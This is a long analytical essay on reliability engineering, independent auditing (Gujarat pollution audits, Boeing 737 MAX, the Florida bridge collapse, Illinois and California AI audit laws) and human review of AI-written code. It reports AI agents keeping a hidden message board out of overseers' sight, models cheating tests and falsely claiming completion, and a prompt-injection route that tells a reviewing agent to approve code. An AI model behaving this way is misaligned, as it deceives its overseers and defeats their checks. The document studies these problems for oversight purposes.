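The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so each failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

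Perrow thought that extra safety devices can make a system less safe by adding complexity. Flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft give this some support. The aircraft carried two versions of its control software in case one failed, and every software problem found in the tests came from the part that managed the duplication, not from the much simpler control software.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They found that these *high-reliability organisations* train constantly, let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency, and reward people for reporting mistakes. In one story from this literature, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could suck it in. His superiors diverted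 the aircraft in the air until someone found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and ended up closer to Perrow's view. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

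Each side can explain away evidence too easily. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky, while a follower of Perrow can always say that a safe plant hasn't had its accident yet. The two views are partly compatible, though, since good practices could make accidents much rarer without eliminating them. Perrow's pessimism hardly applies to the shop, because it can stop taking payments and refund its customers.

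### From spacecraft to advanced AI

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI developers could make advanced systems safe by adopting the practices of other engineering fields. He said that people worried about human extinction had rejected those practices, and called this one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long, with particular behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

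Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked alongside engineers building spacecraft and missile parts, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that those engineers knew exactly what a component should do and in what conditions. He asked what the specification would be for an AI system that can found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run Amazon's cloud computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business. Much of the system's value would come from doing things its owners hadn't imagined.

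Developers could instead specify what the system must never do. Byrnes thinks that a capable system bound only by the letter of the rules would find loopholes, however long the list, and that if developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, the single rule "don't do bad things" would be enough. The second claim seems hasty, since people who sincerely want to behave well still disagree about what that requires, and a detailed specification can settle such questions. A commenter points out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots. Another suggests borrowing from Leveson's methods, in which engineers identify the outcomes they must avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, without describing everything the system should do.

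But Byrnes considers high-reliability engineering the minimum for AI systems able to seize power permanently, because they would have to behave well the first time they got the chance. His former colleagues faced a similar problem when they built a sensor for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not test it first. The sensor worked because they understood it deeply and had checked that understanding against many tests on the ground. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to apply these practices to AI, and that AI companies lack the time and culture to do so.

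The answer may differ from one practice to another, because they don't all need a clear specification, or failures that people survive and learn from:

| Practice | Clear specification | Repeated, survivable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Needed: debits must equal credits | Not needed |
| Fagan's inspections | Needed, to define an error | Helpful, for the lists of common errors |
| The Shuttle group's error analysis | Needed | Needed |
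| Separate verifiers | Helpful, but they can also question it | Not needed |
| Hiding irrelevant information | Needed only to decide what is irrelevant | Not needed |
| Checklists | Needed for each step | Helpful, for choosing the items |
| Incident reporting | Not needed | Needed |

A veteran of chip and vehicle testing, writing on The Foretellix CTO Blog, proposes a method for AI similar to the Shuttle group's. When a model misbehaves, its developers would return to the last version they believed was sound, try a correction, stress-test it hard and repeat until a correction held. They would also turn each failure into a family of new tests and keep a record of the situations they had never checked. The author thinks this suits models that are already mostly well behaved, and that it is far harder to defend against a model that is actively trying to deceive its testers.

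The method also depends on people noticing the failures. According to the same post, OpenAI's agents had been running a hidden message board inside the company's systems since early May 2026. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days.

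## Who checks the auditors and certifiers?

Good working practices only help if people follow them, and the shop's customers can't see whether its engineers do. The shop could hire an audit firm to inspect its reviews and publish a verdict, but then someone has to check the audit firm. This is the philosophers' regress again, made harder because an auditor may be dishonest as well as mistaken.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took the question in the title of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put a wife under guard because the guards can't be trusted either. Hurwicz was less pessimistic. He observed that in everyday life officials enforce many rules fairly well, even though no society has an endless supply of guardians.

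A rulebook lists permitted moves, but people also consider forbidden ones, such as taking a bribe. Hurwicz argues that enforcement succeeds when the forbidden moves are less attractive than the permitted ones. Some officials refuse bribes on principle and have the power to discipline others. Voters can vote out a supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors. Even selfish officials may expose corruption if it helps them. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting. Hurwicz thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, because the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

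Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. No guard is the last check, so a fourth isn't needed. But Hurwicz says the circle works only if watching people makes them honest.

Whether three guards who watch one another in a circle stay honest depends partly on money. Suppose guard 1 steals £90,000, and each of the other two can earn £50,000 by exposing the guard they watch. Guard 1 would have to pay more than £100,000 to keep them both quiet, so the theft isn't worthwhile. If the reward were £40,000, he could pay each of them slightly more than that and still keep nearly £10,000. The guards must also be able to see what the others do, and someone outside the circle has to pay the rewards, punish the thief and reject false accusations.

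It also works much better against dishonesty than against shared error. A guard who takes a bribe knows he has taken it, so a large enough reward or penalty can change his mind. But three engineers who have never thought about time zones could watch one another in a circle, with generous rewards for exposing mistakes, and still honestly approve the same bugs. Rewards may still attract somebody who knows more, which is one reason software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws.

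### Choosing auditors by lottery

The best evidence that incentives can make auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to send the regulator a yearly audit by a firm that they choose and pay. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. Auditors could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

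*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a reform on 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

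Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When the colleges re-measured, only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have been inventing passing readings that would still look believable.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than re-measurement showed. The new rules reduced this gap to about 5 points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution under the new ones, which suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting better auditors.

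About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The difference is partly due to extremely high readings at a few factories under the old rules, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

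Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory was over ten times the limit. Honest reports gave factories little reason to change unless punishment was likely.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution once their pay depended on accuracy, but the study didn't test that change separately. The bonus is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the highest fee was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest, while travelling to a factory and analysing its samples cost about 26,000. An auditor who cared only about that year's income could still have made more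 money by inventing the readings, so the fear of losing future work or certification probably mattered too.

Nobody re-measured the colleges' readings. The colleges never audited factories of this kind, so they had no business to lose by reporting high pollution. Duflo and colleagues warn, however, that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors if the scheme lasted longer. Anyone who suspected the colleges could have sent another team to measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, though few audits are this easy to repeat.

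### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. It had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, whom the company selected and paid.

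Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the FAA, which put their independence in doubt. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, activated wrongly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

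Some of the FAA's own staff also lacked information. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development but submitted no certification documents detailing the change, according to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also found that Boeing's submissions did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function, so reviewers saw it in fragments. The FAA had too few specialists on the project, and its office overseeing Boeing had limited knowledge of some key technical matters. The panel still thought FAA staff would probably have demanded closer scrutiny if they had known all the details of MCAS.

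If the panel is right, the missing information was decisive, and a certifier with no ties to Boeing could have made the same mistake without it. But the information was harder to get because the people best placed to pass it on worked for Boeing. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new employee who acts on the agency's behalf at a manufacturer like Boeing, although the manufacturer still selects and pays them.

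### The second opinion on a Florida bridge

On 15 March 2018, a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University collapsed onto a busy road in Miami, killing six people. Its designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the load on a critical joint and overestimated the joint's strength. Another firm, Louis Berger, had checked the design independently and missed the errors. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) lists this inadequate review as a contributing cause.

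The Board found that Louis Berger was not qualified for this kind of review. The review was also too narrow. The firm's engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the agreed budget and time didn't allow for it. He modelled only the finished bridge, but it collapsed during construction, when the main span was standing without the rest of the structure.

Louis Berger had played no part in designing the bridge, and that kind of independence is the most likely to prevent shared assumptions. It was much less independent financially, because FIGG chose it, paid it and bargained its fee down from $110,000 to $61,000. This arrangement can cause harm even when everyone is honest, because a designer who is confident in the design will want a quick, cheap review and may get one that leaves out the part with the mistake.

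The error was in the plans, so a lack of information does not explain why the design check missed it. A lack of information did matter later, when large cracks appeared near the joint. FIGG's engineers judged that the cracks posed no safety concern and planned a repair, which no independent engineer reviewed. The bridge fell while workers were carrying out the repair.

Gujarat's reforms would have helped more in Florida than at Boeing. If the state had assigned a qualified firm and set a fee that covered checking the joints, FIGG could not have negotiated to leave them out of the review. At Boeing, a randomly assigned certifier would still have needed to be told that MCAS had changed.

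### Illinois and California

Some American states want outside auditors to check the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, concerns catastrophic risks, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The audits begin in 2028 at the earliest.

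Each large developer must publish a plan for managing these risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that this means auditing companies against their own standards. A company could get a good report by faithfully following a weak plan. The requirement is still stronger than New York's. According to the Center, New York initially passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

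Under the Illinois requirements, the developer hires its own auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other beyond payment for the audit, and that the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient.

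The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate approved, addresses the lack of information by giving auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need. It also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and stop them from copying or removing materials, to protect trade secrets and security. Those are legitimate worries, since a leak could help somebody steal a dangerous model. But an auditor without notes or copies may have little evidence to show anyone who later wants to check the audit.

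California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may conduct the AI system audits needed to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are working on the audit.

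Registration is much less demanding than a licence because it requires no examination, and the register must include a statement that California does not endorse the auditors listed. Auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about how accurate their methods are, but they need not make such claims or measure how many problems they miss. More usefully, they must tell the audited company what they could not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. A rule like this might have made the limits of the Florida review harder to overlook.

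The table compares both laws with the reforms in Gujarat. The entries for Illinois follow the audit clause that the Senate approved.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | A lottery | The developer | The state does not assign one |
| Who pays? | A common pool | The developer | The audited company may pay |
| Does anyone repeat a random sample of the work? | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required | Not required, but the state may investigate complaints |
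| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

Both laws therefore look more like Gujarat's old rules, which also had professional requirements, limits on familiarity between auditors and clients, and the threat of removal. AI auditors won't necessarily invent their results. An auditor of a famous company may have a valuable reputation to protect, and whistleblowers protected by California's law could expose misconduct, much as Hurwicz hoped self-interest would. But Hurwicz's guards have to see a fault before they can report it, and neither law requires routine checks for bad audits.

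The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one would break no law. It could match the Gujarat reforms only if the companies voluntarily gave up control over who audits them and let someone repeat part of the auditors' work.

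### Should developers choose their own verifiers?

Several people want private organisations to do more than check compliance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers would have to pay one of these regulators for oversight. Supporters argue that such organisations would understand the technology better than a government agency and that competition would keep their standards up to date. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five private verifiers of this kind, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers.

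AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers that certify them, giving those verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Evidence from Gujarat supports this objection. Auditors there competed vigorously for the business of factories that wanted cheap, favourable reports. Competition could work better if the government regularly tested verifiers' judgements and removed the verifiers that performed badly, since lenient verifiers would then lose business. That would fit Hadfield's idea that governments should hold the private regulators to account, but the government would need to understand the technology well enough to test them.

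Assigning auditors by lottery might not suit AI as well as it suited factories, because there may be only a handful of competent auditors, and learning how a large developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. They accept that reputation may matter more in markets with a few large audit firms, but they think American experience shows that it isn't enough without oversight. A public body could still choose the auditor from a short list and collect the fee from the developer.

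AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that accepted a careless company's assurances could lose its own money, so it would have a strong reason to investigate. This seems promising for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to learn from their claims. It is less convincing for the disasters that worry Illinois most, because an insurer would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse. It might also collect premiums for years without learning that it had misjudged the risk.

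Regulators could add Gujarat's re-measurement to any of these schemes by having a separate team rerun a random fifth of the tests an audit relied on, using the same version of the model. This would be harder than sampling waste water, since results can vary between runs and the team would need access to the model and the skill to test it properly. It would give auditors a good reason not to accept results that nobody could reproduce. But if the model had a dangerous ability that none of the tests was designed to detect, the second team would most likely report the same reassuring result as the first.

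## Does human review still work when an AI system did the work?

Most of the evidence on reviewers comes from reviews of work done by people. If the shop's programmers start letting an AI system write most of their changes, the engineer will still approve or reject the code, but she will have much more to read, and its errors may not be the kinds she is good at catching.

### Twice as many changes

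*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI tools to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes the change part of the program. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

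Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
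| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company now has about 310 pull requests for every 100 it used to have. If the percentages hold for those totals, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more, but they couldn't keep up with the increase in pull requests.

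This was one company, with no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public projects that accept work from coding agents, AI systems that can write a whole change themselves. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's work. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who asked for it, compared with 21.5% for people's. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's therefore depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking her own work.

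Other studies also disagree about how much review AI-written code gets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, people review AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting by contributor removes the gap. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents get more comments than people's, even though projects merge the agents' faster. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' work, and warn that comments from automated tools can inflate such counts.

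### What a flat revert rate can hide

Developers often *revert*, or undo, a change that causes trouble. If weaker review had let many more defects through, we would expect more reverts. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature during the next two weeks. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

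It is much weaker evidence that the reviewers still catch what they used to. The merge rate would also stay high if they approved everything without reading it. Reverts reflect only the defects that somebody noticed and chose to undo, not code that works today but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues add that developers may have used AI for the safer changes, and that rapid growth in the number of new changes lowers the share of reverts.

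Even a perfect count of escaped defects would depend on both the quality of the incoming work and the quality of the review. In the shop's original example, about 4.5% of the changes the engineer approved were bad. Suppose the AI system writes better code than the programmers did, so that 5% of changes are defective instead of 10%, but the engineer is so overloaded that she catches only 20% of the defective changes instead of 60%. About 4.2% of approved changes would then be bad. The manager would see a slight improvement, although the engineer's catch rate had fallen by two-thirds. He would notice the problem only if the AI system's code got worse, or if he planted errors in it and counted how many she found.

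### Believing the machine

Reviewers may also trust an AI system too readily. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

There is little direct evidence about automation bias in people who review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of it as future work. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more of the AI agents' work over time and commented on less of it, but those reviewers may have learned that the work was usually good. In the eye-tracking experiment, reviewers looked longer at the parts of the code labelled as AI-generated, which one wouldn't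 expect if they were simply deferring to the AI.

Recchia and colleagues have better evidence about people judging AI answers to hard questions. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, choosing between two answers after talking to a version of GPT-3.5. The AI system alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, so on balance their own judgement made the results worse. Others, who also read an AI-written argument for each answer, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the AI system alone.

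In the main experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and estimated again. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into to help them check its answer.

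GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The people with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have done. Experts later examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant explained, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

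A person can reasonably become more confident in an answer after looking for contrary evidence and finding none. Suppose research turns up contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts 75% confident should then move to about 80% if she finds none and drop to 33% if she finds some. But her average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 66% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33%). If it rises instead, that suggests people either missed contrary evidence they should have found or gave too much weight to its absence.

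The participants were mostly non-experts judging answers from a model released in 2023. The shop's engineer knows her field and can run a program to see what it does. Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker among experts and under better procedures.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On one of the two tests, which asked factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

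A pair can do well that way without catching any of the AI system's errors on questions the person finds hard. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the AI system is right about 70% of the others, together they score 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Once the AI system also knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears. The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The explanation also wouldn't account for the second test, in which the stories were too long for participants to read in the time allowed and the number of messages made no significant difference.

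### Errors that survive training

The engineer's own decisions may also affect which errors reach her. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding output that people approve of, and an error that a reviewer misses earns the same reward as correct work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors left after such training will therefore be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They write about AI systems that do research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, but the argument applies to any AI system trained this way.

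Suppose, for example, that 1,000 changes by a new AI system contain 100 SQL injection flaws and 100 negative-number flaws. Reviewers catch 65% of the first kind and 21% of the second, as in the holiday experiment, and each round of training removes the share they catch.

| Rounds of training | SQL injections | Negative-number flaws | Catch rate | Flaws that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 43% | 114 |
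| 1 | 35 | 79 | 35% | 75 |
| 2 | 12 | 62 | 28% | 54 |
| 3 | 4 | 49 | 25% | 40 |

The catch rate falls by almost half, but the shop is still better off because far fewer flaws get through. The outcome would be worse if training taught the AI system to disguise flaws instead of avoiding them. If every SQL injection became as hard to spot as a negative-number flaw, there would still be 200 flaws, but reviewers would miss 158 instead of 114. How worrying the argument is depends largely on which effect dominates, and Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment that measures this. Human authors also learn what their reviewers will accept, but Bowkis and colleagues think training puts AI systems under stronger pressure to win approval.

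They do cite measurements of misleading work by current systems. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They add that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. The figures show that AI systems can produce work that looks better than it is, but not that the errors are concentrated where reviewers fail to look.

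Bowkis and colleagues' other reasons for expecting AI errors to be harder to find are also mostly arguments rather than evidence. An AI system may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. In their hypothetical example, an AI system writes a test for whether another AI system is *scheming* (secretly pursuing its own goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the system taking it. People may also review AI-written research hastily because there is so much of it. The software company's figures show that its reviewers were under this pressure, but don't measure how many errors they missed as a result. Bowkis and colleagues also predict that some arguments from systems more capable than today's may rest on concepts that people can't understand at all.

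Pieces of AI-written research may all be wrong for the same reason, because the same model produced them or because they share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. A reviewer could check every paper competently and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Nobody has yet measured how strongly errors are correlated in AI-written safety research.

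How much this matters depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. *Fuzzy* tasks lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe to release.

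Scientists have often been wrong about such questions. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because later work exposed the error, which did no great harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues fear that if people release a dangerous AI system because they misjudged the evidence, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

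### Should AI systems do the reviewing?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, draws a different conclusion from some of the same problems. He argues that people reviewing AI-written code approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, so their review slows everyone down without providing real assurance. He would have a separate coding agent review each routine change. A person would step in when the agent was uncertain, the risk was high, or the law required somebody to answer for the code.

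His paper presents no new data. He argues partly from the fact that coding agents can now fix most of the problems in a standard set of real bug reports, but fixing a reported fault is easier than noticing it in the first place. Some other evidence supports him. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the code behind the papers and found faults in it. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that if the AI reviewer was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

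Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may overlook the same security flaws that similar agents tend to write. He suggests using several different models, and specialised ones for security. The experiments with multiple versions of one program suggest this would help, but less than if the models' errors were independent. He also acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in a program that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

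His case against human reviewers relies partly on how few serious bugs they find. But a reviewer who catches few errors can still be worth having if the other reviewers miss those errors, as with the shop's extra reviewer.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, provide evidence that people notice different things than AI reviewers do, at least in *agent instruction files*. These files tell a coding agent how to work on a particular program, such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files in 446 pull requests. They then gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the rest of each project's files.

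The three AI reviewers raised 1.3%, 3.2% and 3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns, and 6.9% between them. They raised one of the 146 complaints that an instruction was too trivial to be useful, and none of the 38 about files or practices that had never existed in the project. The developers who wrote the changes later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three had missed, so most were probably substantive. This figure partly reflects the study's method, because the researchers had used the developers' responses when deciding which concerns were valid.

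The percentages differ from ordinary catch rates because the test counted only concerns that people had raised. An AI reviewer got no credit for finding a real problem that they had all overlooked. In one case, two AI reviewers told an author that Java 25, not Java 21, was the latest version with long-term support. Yang and colleagues call this an invention, but Java 25 did become such a version in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have had information from after the change.

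AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools recover 20–32% of reviewers' concerns and another in which the best reaches 73–77%. An AI reviewer can often catch mistakes in a program by compiling it and running its tests, but no test can establish whether an instruction ought to exist. For example, one human reviewer asked whether the project wanted AI systems to use a particular feature, which only the people running the project could decide.

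The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Monperrus is mainly concerned with detecting errors in code, while many of the concerns Yang and colleagues collected are about the project's goals. Monperrus would also keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The shop might let an AI system look for faults in the payment program but would still want a person to read the instructions it gives its agents. Such review is rare at present. More than 70% of the 2,870 instruction-file changes Yang and colleagues examined had received no substantive review from anyone.

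### Judging work you could not do

A person who knows what she wants may still be unable to tell whether she has got it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2023) compares people who hope AI systems will solve alignment for them to the client in a comedy sketch. She asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink, and can't understand why he objects. Such a client may accept bad work without realising it, and so have no reason to ask for anything better. Johnswentworth thinks the remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject herself.

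Jonathan Paulson replied that this argument proves far too much. People constantly pay for mental work they couldn't do themselves, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone, and Boeing's chief executive could not design a whole aeroplane, yet the products work fairly well.

Wentworth answered that such arrangements usually succeed for other reasons, either because the buyer could have done each part of the work himself or because the product is standardised and other experts can spot bad work even if customers can't. His uncle, who runs a septic business, paid a programmer to write an app for tracking customers, and the app was a mess. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people can see that an app is slow and full of bugs without knowing programming. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know programming to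 pick a competent developer.

Both sides have a point, because a product can be easy to judge in one respect and very hard in another. Anyone could see that the 737 MAX flew, but its passengers had no way of seeing what a single faulty sensor could make it do. A commenter called DirectedEvolution argued that people who can't build a rocket can still offer a prize for landing on the Moon, because everyone can see whether the astronauts get there and back. He and Wentworth agreed that alignment currently has no such test.

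Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), tries to identify the kinds of work that people can judge well. The easiest to judge is work that aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Sciences like biology and physics come next, since experiments can contradict a theory and people can check the mathematics. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work, even though they still have to interpret the results. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are much harder to judge, because people can only think and argue about them, and still disagree.

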